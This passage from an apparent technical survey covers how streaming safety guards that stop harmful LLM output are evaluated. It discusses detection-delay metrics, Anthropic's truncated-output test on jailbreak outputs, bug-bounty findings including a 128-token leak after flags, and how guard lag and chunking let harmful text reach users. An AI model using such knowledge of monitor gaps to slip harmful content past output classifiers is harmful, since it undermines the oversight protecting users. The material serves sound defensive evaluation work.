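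Sadeque, Xu and Bethard (2018), in *Measuring the Latency of Depression Detection in Social Media*, proposed latency-weighted F1, which multiplies the ordinary F1 by a speed factor. Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, give the competition's version:

penalty(k) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−p(k − 1)))

speed = 1 − (median penalty over correct alerts)

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × speed

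An alert after the first post has no penalty. Sadeque and colleagues chose p so that the penalty reaches 0.5 at the median number of posts per user. The competition uses p = 0.0078, so its penalty reaches 0.5 at about 142 posts.

Sadeque and colleagues calculated latency over all users at risk, including those the system missed. Parapar and colleagues use only the users the system detected, because a missed user never produces an alert. Misses still lower the competition's score because F1 includes recall.

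### The two guards under both scores

Suppose guards A and B each judge ten unsafe and ten safe answers of 20 sentences, and each wrongly stops one safe answer. Both catch five unsafe answers at the second sentence. A misses the other five, and B catches them at the tenth. Let k count sentences, with c_fn = c_tp = 1 and c_fp = 0.5, the share of unsafe answers. With o = 5, the ERDE scores are:

A: (5 × 0.047 + 5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.287

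B: (5 × 0.047 + 5 × 0.993 + 1 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.285

| Score | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| ERDE, o = 5 (lower is better) | 0.287 | 0.285 |
| ERDE, o = 10 (lower is better) | 0.275 | 0.150 |
| Latency-weighted F1, p = 0.0078 (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Latency-weighted F1, p = 0.366 (higher is better) | 0.51 | 0.42 |

With o = 5, ERDE gives the guards nearly the same error, because it penalises a catch at the tenth sentence almost as much as a miss. With o = 10, B's error is just over half of A's.

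With the competition's p, latency-weighted F1 barely changes with delay, because 20 sentences is very short compared with hundreds of posts. The last row uses a p that sets the penalty to 0.5 at the fourth sentence, and A scores higher there. B's five extra catches are late enough to lower its median speed by more than they raise its F1. If B missed one of those five answers, its median trigger would move back to the second sentence and its score would rise from 0.42 to 0.74. A score that improves when a guard misses harmful text is unsafe to optimise. ERDE doesn't have this problem as long as c_tp is no higher than c_fn, because it then never penalises a late catch more than a miss.

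### Criticisms and current practice

Parapar and colleagues object that ERDE's delay cost rises to 1 too quickly, that a perfect system doesn't score 0, and that the result is hard to interpret. Their 2025 results illustrate the last problem. Of the 909 users, 102 were depressed. Several systems raised an alert about everyone and had an ERDE of 0.10 with o = 50. Another run found only about one of the 102 and scored 0.11. The best systems scored 0.03. A reader who didn't know that both extremes score about 0.1 might mistake either result for a low error rate. The run that found about one user also had a perfect speed of 1.00, much like guard A, but its F1 was only 0.02.

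*Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (Trotzek and colleagues, 2018) proposed a version of ERDE that uses the percentage of posts read instead of the number. Parapar and colleagues reply that nobody knows in advance how much a person will post. TTD has the same limitation in live use, because the full length of an answer remains unknown if the guard stops it. A developer can therefore calculate TTD only on stored answers.

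Another objection is that ERDE counts delay from the first post. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) describes a competition in which even the "negative" users were at some risk, and the systems had to recognise when a user crossed a critical threshold. A guard that checks an answer about poisons has a similar task, because the subject is risky from the first word but the text may become unsafe only later, or never.

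The 2026 competition kept both scores for its depression task. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) reports results for ten teams, whose median correct alerts came after 2 to 14 discussion threads out of 500. Speed was therefore between 0.95 and 1.00, so weighting F1 by speed lowered it by at most four points and did little to separate the teams.

Chiu's own system used a small neural network to learn when to alert, and it alerted only after three confident decisions in a row. In cross-validation, this cut ERDE from 0.037 to 0.029 compared with a fixed threshold. The gain mostly vanished in the official test, where the fixed threshold scored 0.08 on ERDE and 0.70 on latency-weighted F1, while the three learned versions scored 0.07 to 0.08 and 0.63 to 0.70. Chiu's paper also defines speed with ERDE's delay curve, which would give 1.00 for a median alert at the eighth thread. The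 official speed of 0.97 fits the competition's own formula instead, so anyone who reports a speed score should include the formula.

### What a guard evaluation would have to decide

To use either score, a guard's developer would need to choose a unit for k, such as characters or tokens, and a point from which to count. Counting from the onset makes more sense than counting from the start, but the developer must then decide whether a trigger before the onset is a success, a false positive or something in between. *Cogniscope* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for detecting cognitive decline, reports both ERDE and the delay from onset. It also compares systems at fixed false positive rates, as Zibakhsh and colleagues do for guards.

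The penalty for a wrongful stop also needs thought, because under Losada and Crestani's rule it depends on the share of unsafe answers. One miss counts as much as two wrongful stops on a test set that is half unsafe, and as much as 100 in a product where 1% of answers are unsafe. The same guard could therefore rank first on one set and last on the other, even if its error rates were identical on both.

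The penalty for delay is the hardest choice because it depends on the kind of harm. A film spoiler can do all its harm in a single word, such as "brother". Instructions for a weapon may do more damage with each step, while an insult does most of its damage at once. The penalty also depends on the product. With SentGuard's buffer, a flag on the first unsafe sentence comes in time to prevent harm, because the user never sees that sentence. Neither o nor p can represent all of these differences. However, Losada and Crestani require only that the penalty rise with delay, so a developer could replace their curve with an estimate of how much harmful content reached the user.

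The SentGuard paper uses neither ERDE nor latency-weighted F1. The published tests of KT's guard, SCM and StreamGuard also report accuracy and timing separately, so readers must decide how many extra misses an earlier stop is worth.

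## What the user had already seen: the truncated-output test of Constitutional Classifiers

Reading the text that had appeared before a classifier stopped the output is a more direct way to judge whether it stopped in time. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this in an appendix to *Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes the predecessor of the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their main automated tests mostly used complete outputs. A classifier could flag every harmful answer in such a test and still give little protection in deployment if it fired only after the dangerous details had appeared.

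### A classifier trained to fire early

The tested system had two classifiers meant to block information about chemical weapons. One received the user's request and the other received only the model's answer, so the output classifier could not learn the prompt shortcut that HaloGuard's base guard learned.

The output classifier scores every token, and the system applies the first-flag rule. In training, every prefix gets the label of the whole answer, so the classifier learns to predict how an answer will turn out. If y is that label and p(t) the prediction after t tokens, the loss adds up the errors at every position:

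L = λL_NTP + [BCE(y, p(1)) + … + BCE(y, p(T))]

BCE is the standard loss for a yes-or-no prediction. L_NTP is the loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the model close to its original task. At first, p(t) is the score at token t. Over the first three-quarters of training, it gradually becomes the highest score up to that token. This matches how the classifier is used, since a single high score stops the answer and later low scores can't restart it.

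Labels like these encourage early triggers, which probably cause more false positives. Sharma and colleagues limited false positives when they set the thresholds, and measured an increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on a sample of real traffic. If they used only the verdict on each complete output, the increase could be larger in streaming, because the first-flag rule can only add to the flags raised on complete outputs.

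### Cutting answers at the trigger

The test replays stored outputs:

1. Collect 10,000 complete outputs from jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.
2. Run the system on them. It blocked 96.70% of the attempts.
3. Select the attempts that the output classifier blocked and the input classifier had let through.
4. Cut each of these outputs at the token where the score first exceeded the threshold.
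5. Have a language model compare the remaining text with a "helpful-only" model's answer to the same harmful question. A helpful-only model is one trained to help even with harmful requests.

The judge found 117 of the cut outputs harmful, which is 1.17% of all attempts. Under an ordinary streaming verdict, all 117 would count as successes. Counting them as failures lowers the system's success rate from 96.70% to 95.53%.

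Adding the roughly 330 attempts that the system never blocked gives an upper limit of about 447 attempts, or 4.5%, in which harmful text reached the user by the judge's standard. Some of the unblocked outputs may have been harmless.

### 117 out of how many?

The 1.17% describes the whole system. It says little about whether the output classifier fires in time, because the total includes every attempt that the input classifier stopped before any answer appeared. The better measure is the share of cut outputs that were already harmful, but the appendix doesn't give the number of cut outputs. It can't be more than 9,670, so the share is at least 1.2%. It could be much higher:

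| Attempts stopped by the input classifier | Outputs cut | Share already harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,670 | 1.2% |
| 5,000 | 4,670 | 2.5% |
| 8,000 | 1,670 | 7.0% |
| 9,000 | 670 | 17.5% |

Another experiment in the paper suggests that the input classifier blocks most of the attacks that get past the model's own safety training. On a sample of prompts from people paid to attack the system, about 14% of attacks succeeded against the safety training alone. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers and prompts differed from those in the truncation test, so the missing number can't be calculated from these results, but they make the lower rows of the table more plausible than the first.

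The test also lacks a control. Some jailbreaks degrade the model's answers, and Sharma and colleagues suspect that their test set contains many of this kind. If the full answer was useless, the truncated version would be harmless too, and the test would wrongly count it as stopped in time by the classifier. Running the same judge on the uncut outputs would show how many were harmful in the first place.

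### What the judge counts as harmful

The figure of 117 depends on how much information the judge requires before it calls a text harmful. The paper describes two ways of comparing an output with a helpful-only answer, but the appendix doesn't specify which one the truncation test used.

The first uses a rubric, which a language model builds by listing the key topics in five helpful-only answers and merging the lists. In the automated tests, an output counts as a successful jailbreak if it covers at least two of these topics and at least a quarter as many as a typical helpful-only answer, and another model confirms the result in a final check. The paid attackers had to cover at least half as many topics as a typical answer. If a typical answer covers 12 topics, the two thresholds are three and six, so a truncated output that covers four would count as harmful under the lower threshold but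 not the higher one.

The second method uses a model to judge whether the output contains enough of the reference answer's information. The model's instructions list completeness as a criterion, which is a problem because this test deliberately cuts outputs short. A judge that requires most of the answer could fail to flag a text that reveals one dangerous step.

Sharma and colleagues also found weaknesses in rubric grading. Long answers could score well just because of their length, and rubrics sometimes failed to separate general knowledge from usable instructions. Truncating an answer removes the advantage of length, which may be fair, but it may also hide a short, serious leak.

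Even a small error rate in the judge could change the result considerably. If 4,670 outputs were cut and the judge wrongly called 2% of them harmful, about 93 of the 117 would be mistakes. Experts could check for these mistakes by reading all 117, along with a random sample of the outputs the judge passed.

### Why position is a poor guide to harm

Stopping the film review just before the word "brother" prevents the spoiler, but stopping one word later does not. Time to detection is nearly the same for both stops, while the truncation test gives them opposite results.

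The two kinds of measure can also give opposite results. Suppose a 2,000-token answer begins with 1,800 tokens of harmless history, and the guard stops it there. Its time to detection is 0.90, which looks slow, but the user has learned nothing dangerous. If another answer of the same length gives the crucial fact at once and the guard stops it after 100 tokens, its time to detection is only 0.05, but the user has already learned that fact.

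Detection delay handles the first answer better because it counts from the onset. But it counts every token after the onset equally, even though one token may give the thief's name and the next fifty may only repeat the name. The truncation test doesn't need onset labels, so a developer can run it on any harmful answers that have a reference answer.

The truncated-output test gives a yes-or-no verdict, so a text that barely crosses the threshold counts the same as a nearly complete set of instructions. It would be useful to also report the average share of rubric topics revealed. A classifier that stopped every answer at the first token would get a perfect score, as it would on Qwen3GuardTest, so the result needs a streaming false positive rate beside it.

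### Later classifiers may fire later

The 1.17% figure may not apply to Anthropic's newer classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* replaces the output classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question and checks new tokens in batches. Harmful text that appears early in a batch isn't checked until the batch is full.

The linear probes in the same paper average their scores over a sliding window of tokens, so one stray high score doesn't end an answer. Their training also lets them rate a prefix harmless if only later text makes it harmful. Both changes should reduce false flags, but they probably also make the probes trigger later, closer to the harmful text or after it. Repeating the truncation test on both generations would show whether more harmful text now gets through before the stop.

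The newer paper's main evidence comes from people attacking live systems. Graders took the answers attackers got to eight questions and compared them with an unprotected model's answers. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of the unprotected model's. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. With only two cases, the lower rate could easily be due to chance.

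This kind of test can detect harmful text released before the classifier stops a response, since it measures what the attacker receives. But the totals combine late stops with answers the classifier never flagged, and a developer would fix those two problems differently.

### From tokens to seconds

Cutting an output at the trigger assumes that nothing more reaches the user. That assumption failed when Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for attacking an earlier prototype. An implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged harmful content. One attack appeared to work on every question until Sharma and colleagues traced the result to this error. Replaying stored text would not have revealed it.

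Even without an error, the guard needs time to compute a score, and the model may keep writing in the meantime. If the model generates v tokens a second, the guard's verdict takes d seconds to stop the output, and the product holds back the latest b tokens, then

text shown after the trigger = vd − b, or zero if b is larger than vd.

For d, a developer needs the time that one check takes, which can differ greatly from the average computing time per token. On one H100 graphics processor, HaloGuard 2.0 takes 23.7 milliseconds to score the next token of 64 answers at once. Lenin and colleagues divide this by 64 to get 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer, which is an average of the computing time used. Each answer still waits the full 23.7 milliseconds for its score, because all 64 are scored in the same step. Scoring a single answer takes almost as long, at 22.2 milliseconds per step,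 because most of that time is spent starting the computation.

At 100 tokens a second, the model writes about 2.4 tokens during one step. The averaged figure would wrongly suggest 0.04.

Even the 2.4 assumes that the guard keeps up. At one token per step, HaloGuard scores only about 42 tokens a second for each answer, so it falls further behind a model that writes 100. By the time it scored the 100th token, the model would have written 237, and the user could have seen 137 tokens past the trigger. A developer has three ways to avoid this:

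- Make the model wait for the guard. Answers in Anthropic's traffic average 607 tokens, and an answer of that length would take about 14 seconds instead of 6.
- Score several waiting tokens in each step. If a step still took 23.7 milliseconds, a new token would wait for up to one step and then take another to score, so the lag would be about 2.4 to 4.7 tokens.
- Use a faster guard, or spread the answers over more hardware if that shortens each step.

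Lenin and colleagues note that their guard adds no delay when each of its steps takes less time than the model's. This holds for models that write fewer than 42 tokens a second.

For the most severe policies, they advise holding back a short buffer of text. The buffer has to cover both the detection delay and the guard's computing time, because the text between the onset and the trigger is harmful too. If the guard fires 5 tokens after the onset and the verdict arrives another 5 tokens later, a 10-token buffer keeps all the harmful text from the user and delays the answer by only a tenth of a second. But if the 5-token detection delay is a median, this buffer will be too short for up to half of the detections.

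The truncation test could help a developer choose the buffer size. The developer could cut each output at the trigger and again 10, 50 and 128 tokens later, then run the judge on every version. If the share of outputs judged harmful hardly rises over the first 50 tokens, a small lag matters little. A steep rise would justify a larger buffer or a faster guard.

### The cost of reading everything again

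A guard that rereads the whole answer at every check gets slower as the answer grows. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team compared the running time of its full-text guard, which reread the entire answer so far after every 32 tokens, with that of Qwen3Guard-Stream, which scores each new token without reprocessing the earlier ones. The streaming guard's time grew roughly in proportion to the answer's length, while the full-text guard's grew much faster.

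This is because the rereading guard goes back to the start of the answer at each check, every 32 tokens. After n checks, it has processed 32 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 16n(n + 1) tokens. For an answer of 1,024 tokens, that is 16,896 tokens, or 16.5 times the length of the answer. Running time may differ by another factor, because a model reads a block of text faster than it processes the same tokens one by one. The report gives only relative times, so we can't calculate the lag in seconds from them.

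The experiment also tests the most wasteful form of rereading. A guard can instead store its work on the earlier text and process only the new part, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* relies on this kind of caching to limit the computation its exchange classifier needs. But caching doesn't remove the wait between checks. With a check every 32 tokens, the guard may not see a harmful token until 31 more have been generated, which takes 0.31 seconds at 100 tokens a second. That is 13 times as long as one HaloGuard step, so for a guard like this the check schedule can matter more than the speed of the computation.

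Anthropic's classifiers now add much less compute than they once did. Sharma and colleagues estimated that their two classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, assuming for simplicity that the output classifier read only complete answers. Anthropic puts the figure for its newer system at about 1%. In that system, a probe that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In separate experiments described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, linear probes matched a classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model while adding almost no compute.

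A two-stage system can use little compute on average and still be slow to check harmful exchanges, because the second check runs on the exchanges most likely to be harmful. If text keeps streaming during that check, d in the formula has to include both stages.

### What two toolkits offer developers

OpenAI's guardrails library has two modes. The default completes every check before the user sees anything, and the documentation recommends it where compliance is critical. The streaming mode checks the user's input first, then shows the answer while the output checks run. OpenAI recommends this mode for low-risk uses where speed matters. It warns that violating text may "briefly appear", but doesn't estimate how much. The text also stays visible unless the application removes it, and by then a user may have read or copied it.

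NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails likewise leaves streaming off by default when output checks are in use. When streaming is on, it shows text before checking it unless a developer changes the setting. *Stream Smarter and Safer*, NVIDIA's introduction to the feature, leaves the application to handle any objectionable text that has already reached the user. It also says that checking chunk by chunk keeps unsafe content from being exposed, which can be true only if each chunk is checked before it is shown.

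Chunk size matters in either order. NVIDIA recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context. It says 128-token chunks give faster responses, but the checks may miss violations that span two chunks. The table applies the toolkits' settings to a 600-token answer generated at 100 tokens a second, ignoring the time the checks take.

| Setting | Wait for the first text | Text from a failed check that the user may see |
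|---|---|---|
| Check the whole answer first (default in both toolkits) | 6 seconds | none |
| NeMo, "safety-first" example: check each 300-token chunk, then show it | 3 seconds | none |
| NeMo, streaming defaults: show each 200-token chunk, then check it | up to 2 seconds | up to 200 tokens |
| NeMo, "low-latency" example: show each 50-token chunk, then check it | up to 0.5 seconds | up to 50 tokens |
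| OpenAI, streaming mode | almost none | whatever arrives before the checks finish |

The waits in the third and fourth rows are upper limits because NVIDIA's configuration guide and article differ on when users see text. According to the guide, the toolkit fills a whole chunk before showing any of it, but according to the article, users receive tokens as the model generates them. A developer should measure which happens, because if the guide is right, the default settings make users wait and still show them unchecked text.

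Even if a guard finishes checking each chunk before the user sees it, earlier chunks may already have revealed part of the harm by the time the guard detects it. SentGuard's one-sentence buffer and the pattern guard in *Withholding the Completing Chunk* have the same limit.

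## What the protocols share and where they differ, with one worked example

The main published tests make different choices on six points, and each choice can change a guard's score.

| Guard and test | Checks | Stopping rule | Source of labels | Flag before the onset | Missed unsafe response | Source of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KT's guard | every 100 characters | first flag | label for the whole response | a detection, and lowers TTD | left out of TTD | stored Korean answers |
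| SCM on FineHarm | every token | four flags in total | existing labels, or a vote of three moderation systems | a detection | lowers F1 | stored answers, mostly from WildGuard |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream on 813 responses | every token | two flags in a row | people marked the first unsafe sentence | an error | an error | public safety datasets |
| StreamGuard on the same 813 | every Qwen token | two flags in a row | the same marks | on time | a separate category | the same responses |
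| HaloGuard's base guard on matched pairs | every token | one very high score or a run of high ones | onset fixed when the text was generated | a negative delay | makes the pair wrong | generated for the test |
| Kelp on StreamGuardBench | every token | first flag | mostly a language model's label for the whole response | a detection | lowers F1 | the protected model's own answers |
| SentGuard on five test sets | every sentence or clause | first flag | label for the whole response | a detection, and lowers the mean first detection sentence | apparently counted at the last sentence | stored answers |
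| Anthropic's truncated-output test | every token | first flag | a language model judges the text left after the cut | a success if that text is harmless | never cut, so never judged | stored jailbreak outputs |

All eight tests apply a stopping rule to a guard's scores on growing prefixes. *SentGuard* writes the check schedule as an increasing list of token positions. For a response of T tokens, a token-level guard has the schedule (1, 2, …, T). A full-text guard has the schedule (T), so full-text classification is a special case of streaming with one check.

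### Which published numbers can't be compared

The timing percentages don't show which guard needs the least text, because they mostly reflect when each guard checks and how long the responses are. KT's prefix-trained guard fired 49.3% of the way through unsafe responses on KT's set, SCM fired at 18% on FineHarm, and SentGuard fired at 9.0% on StreamSafe. But KT's responses were short and its guard had to wait for the first 100 characters, while SCM read long responses and could fire at the fourth token.

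The tests also differ in how they treat a flag that comes before the onset. An early flag improves KT's TTD and counts as on time in *Predict, Don't React*, but it counts as an error in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. Lenin and colleagues treat it as a possible sign that the guard is judging the prompt.

These papers use "F1" in three ways. Lee and colleagues calculate it for unsafe responses. *From Judgment to Interference* averages the F1 for harmful responses and the F1 for benign ones, and calls the result macro F1. Lenin and colleagues use "macro F1" for the average of the unsafe F1 over six benchmarks.

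Two papers that name the same test set may not run the same test. Llama Guard 3's full-text F1 on Safe-RLHF is 88.7 in *SentGuard* but 45.2 in the results that Lenin and colleagues reproduce from the Qwen Team. For WildGuard, the two figures are 92.3 and 64.2. The papers probably used different Safe-RLHF responses or labels rather than different guard settings, because their scores for these guards on BeaverTails, XSTest and WildGuardTest differ by at most 1.2 points.

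Labels can also be wrong, or follow a policy that the guard's developers don't share. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 benchmark errors made by an intermediate version of HaloGuard. They attributed 19.4% to mistaken labels and 18.1% to policy disagreements, though some errors had more than one cause. The developers were judging their own guard by their own policy, which may have inflated both shares. But even if only half of these cases are real, a difference of a point or two between guards on such benchmarks is weak evidence that one is better.

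Some guards have a third verdict between safe and unsafe, and their scores depend on whether the tester counts it as safe or unsafe. On the Chinese responses in the PolST test set, the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream model has an F1 of 90.9 if "controversial" counts as unsafe and 70.5 if it counts as safe. SentGuard has a similar label, "uncertain", and a product can respond to it by stopping the output or by continuing to monitor it.

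Comparisons within one paper avoid many of these problems, but they can still fail to separate the quality of a guard's scores from the effect of its stopping rule. Fang and colleagues ran each rival streaming guard with its default rule, which is a sensible way to test the guards as released but doesn't show which one gives the best scores.

Lenin and colleagues' before-and-after comparison has the same limitation. Their base guard stopped a response after one score of 0.91 or three consecutive scores of 0.86, while the released guard used a different rule. They chose the best rule they could find for each model, so neither was at an obvious disadvantage, but the 10.9-point gain in average F1 still combines the effects of the rule change and the extra training.

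### One guard, six responses, five results

An invented example shows how much the schedule and the stopping rule can matter when everything else stays fixed. A guard scores each token of six ten-token responses. Responses U1, U2 and U3 are unsafe, and S1, S2 and S3 are safe. A score of 0.5 or more is a flag.

| Response | Onset | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
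| U1 | 4 | .1 | .1 | .2 | .6 | .8 | .9 | .9 | .9 | .9 | .9 |
| U2 | 7 | .1 | .6 | .2 | .1 | .2 | .3 | .4 | .7 | .8 | .9 |
| U3 | 9 | .1 | .1 | .1 | .1 | .1 | .1 | .1 | .2 | .4 | .6 |
| S1 | – | .1 | .1 | .2 | .1 | .1 | .1 | .1 | .1 | .1 | .1 |
| S2 | – | .2 | .7 | .3 | .2 | .1 | .1 | .1 | .1 | .1 | .1 |
| S3 | – | .6 | .7 | .4 | .6 | .3 | .2 | .2 | .1 | .1 | .1 |

The next table gives the token at which each rule fires. A dash means that it never does.

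| Rule | U1 | U2 | U3 | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text only | 10 | 10 | 10 | – | – | – |
| First flag at any token | 4 | 2 | 10 | – | 2 | 1 |
| Two flags in a row | 5 | 9 | – | – | – | 2 |
| Three flags in total | 6 | 9 | – | – | – | 4 |
| First flag, checking only tokens 5 and 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 | – | – | – |

Under the three-flag rule, for example, U2's isolated flag at token 2 still counts toward the three when two more follow at tokens 8 and 9. S3's three flags are at tokens 1, 2 and 4.

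These triggers determine the scores. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and TTD is averaged over caught responses only, as in KT's test.

| Rule | TP, FP, FN | F1 | BER | TTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text only | 3, 0, 0 | 6/6 = 1.00 | (0/3 + 0/3) / 2 = 0 | – |
| First flag at any token | 3, 2, 0 | 6/8 = 0.75 | (2/3 + 0/3) / 2 = 0.33 | (4 + 2 + 10) / 30 = 53% |
| Two flags in a row | 2, 1, 1 | 4/6 = 0.67 | (1/3 + 1/3) / 2 = 0.33 | (5 + 9) / 20 = 70% |
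| Three flags in total | 2, 1, 1 | 4/6 = 0.67 | (1/3 + 1/3) / 2 = 0.33 | (6 + 9) / 20 = 75% |
| First flag, checking only tokens 5 and 10 | 3, 0, 0 | 6/6 = 1.00 | (0/3 + 0/3) / 2 = 0 | (5 + 10 + 10) / 30 = 83% |

The guard classifies every full response correctly, but the first-flag rule stops two of the three safe ones. Waiting for a second or third flag lets S2 finish but misses U3, whose only flag is on its last token. BER is 0.33 under these three rules, although the first-flag rule makes two wrongful stops and the other two each make one wrongful stop and one miss.

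Which of these rules scores better depends on which F1 is used. The first-flag rule has a higher F1 for unsafe responses than two flags in a row, 0.75 compared with 0.67. But it passes only one of the three safe responses, so its F1 for safe responses is 0.50 and its macro F1, as *From Judgment to Interference* defines it, is about 0.63. Two flags in a row scores 0.67 on both kinds of response, so its macro F1 is higher, at 0.67.

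### How an early mistake improves the timing

Detection delay is the trigger's token number minus the onset's.

| Rule | U1 | U2 | U3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flag at any token | 0 | −5 | +1 |
| Two flags in a row | +1 | +2 | missed |
| Three flags in total | +2 | +2 | missed |
| First flag, checking only tokens 5 and 10 | +1 | +3 | +1 |

A delay of 0 means the guard fired on the first unsafe token. If the product shows each token immediately, the user has already seen that token, so for delays of 0 or more, the number of exposed unsafe tokens is the delay plus one. The method for converting an onset from characters to tokens can also shift these figures slightly. Lenin and colleagues treat a token as unsafe if the onset falls anywhere inside it.

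Under the first-flag rule, U2 stops at token 2, five tokens before anything unsafe appears. The score drops to 0.2 at the next token, and S2, which never becomes unsafe, has a similar spike at the same place, so the flag looks more like a false alarm than a correct prediction. It still improves the rule's TTD by 20 percentage points. Without that spike, the guard would have stopped U2 at token 8, and TTD would have been (4 + 8 + 10) / 30, or 73%.

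Averaging the delays doesn't solve this. Under the first-flag rule, the guard fired early on only one response, but that one brings the mean delay to −1.3 tokens, which makes the guard look slightly early in general. If the marked unsafe sentence ran from the onset to the end of each response, the Qwen Team's measure would give two hits out of three, while *Predict, Don't React* would count all three triggers as on time.

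The two waiting rules also look faster than they should, because their TTD leaves out U3, which they missed. Counting a miss as 100% raises TTD from 70% to 80% for two flags in a row and from 75% to 83% for three in total. The three-flag rule then ties with the rule that checks only tokens 5 and 10. That rule caught every unsafe response, but it caught U3 only at the last token, which also counts as 100%.

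### Why the best row is partly luck

Checking only tokens 5 and 10 gives a perfect F1 because the false flags in S2 and S3 have faded by token 5. Other intervals, each with a final check at token 10, give different results:

| First-flag rule, checking | F1 |
|---|---|
| every token | 0.75 |
| every 2 tokens | 0.75 |
| every 3 tokens | 1.00 |
| every 4 tokens | 0.86 |
| every 5 tokens | 1.00 |

Checking every four tokens does worse than checking every three because token 4 happens to be one of S3's false flags. A large test set would average out such accidents unless false flags tend to occur at the same place in many responses, such as the opening words.

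The threshold affects the ranking too. Suppose the guard checks every token and must not stop any of the safe responses. If thresholds are set in steps of 0.1, the first-flag rule needs 0.8 and the two waiting rules need 0.7. All three rules then catch U1 and U2 and miss U3, with a TTD of 70% for the first flag, 75% for two in a row and 85% for three in total. In this example, at equal false positive rates, waiting for more flags delays detection without catching more unsafe responses. The example uses the same six responses to choose the thresholds and evaluate the rules, so the first-flag rule's advantage may not hold on new data.

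### What a report must state

For others to compare a streaming result, its authors need to give:

- The check schedule and the text that the guard reads at each check. Halving the interval between checks made Llama Guard 3 stop almost ten times as many of KT's safe responses. HaloGuard scores long answers in two windows, one anchored at the start and one at the end, to catch harm hidden behind filler. The end of a live answer keeps moving, so a developer also has to explain when the guard re-scores the second window.
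- The stopping rule, its thresholds, the data used to choose them and the treatment of any middle label. Counting "controversial" as safe lowered Qwen3Guard-Stream's F1 on PolST by 20 points.
- The exact version of the test set, its share of unsafe responses, who wrote the responses and who labelled them. Llama Guard 3's two scores on Safe-RLHF are 43.5 points apart. ADTGuard ranked last of three guards on WildGuard's original answers and first on Qwen3-8B's answers to the same prompts.
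- The FPR and FNR for both streaming and full text, with the number of verdicts that changed in each direction. KT's merged guard changed about 1,185 verdicts on Kor Ethical QA while its F1 moved by only 0.08 points.
- The share of triggers before the onset, separately from the delay of the others. HaloGuard's base guard typically fired 40 tokens before the harm began, which would have looked like excellent speed in a TTD.
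- The treatment of misses in every average. *SentGuard* gives a formula that leaves them out, but its published means make sense only if they are included.
- The amount of text that reaches the user before a stop takes effect, and the generation speed. In the prototype that Sharma and colleagues opened to attackers, up to 128 more tokens got through after a flag. SentGuard adds 36 milliseconds to an answer at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, but 102.5 milliseconds at 320, because the model then finishes a sentence before the guard has checked the previous one.
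- Where possible, the score at every check for every response, including the checks after the trigger. Without these scores, outsiders can't tell why KT's streaming recall appeared to fall at thresholds above 0.5. With them, anyone can apply a different stopping rule to the same guard.
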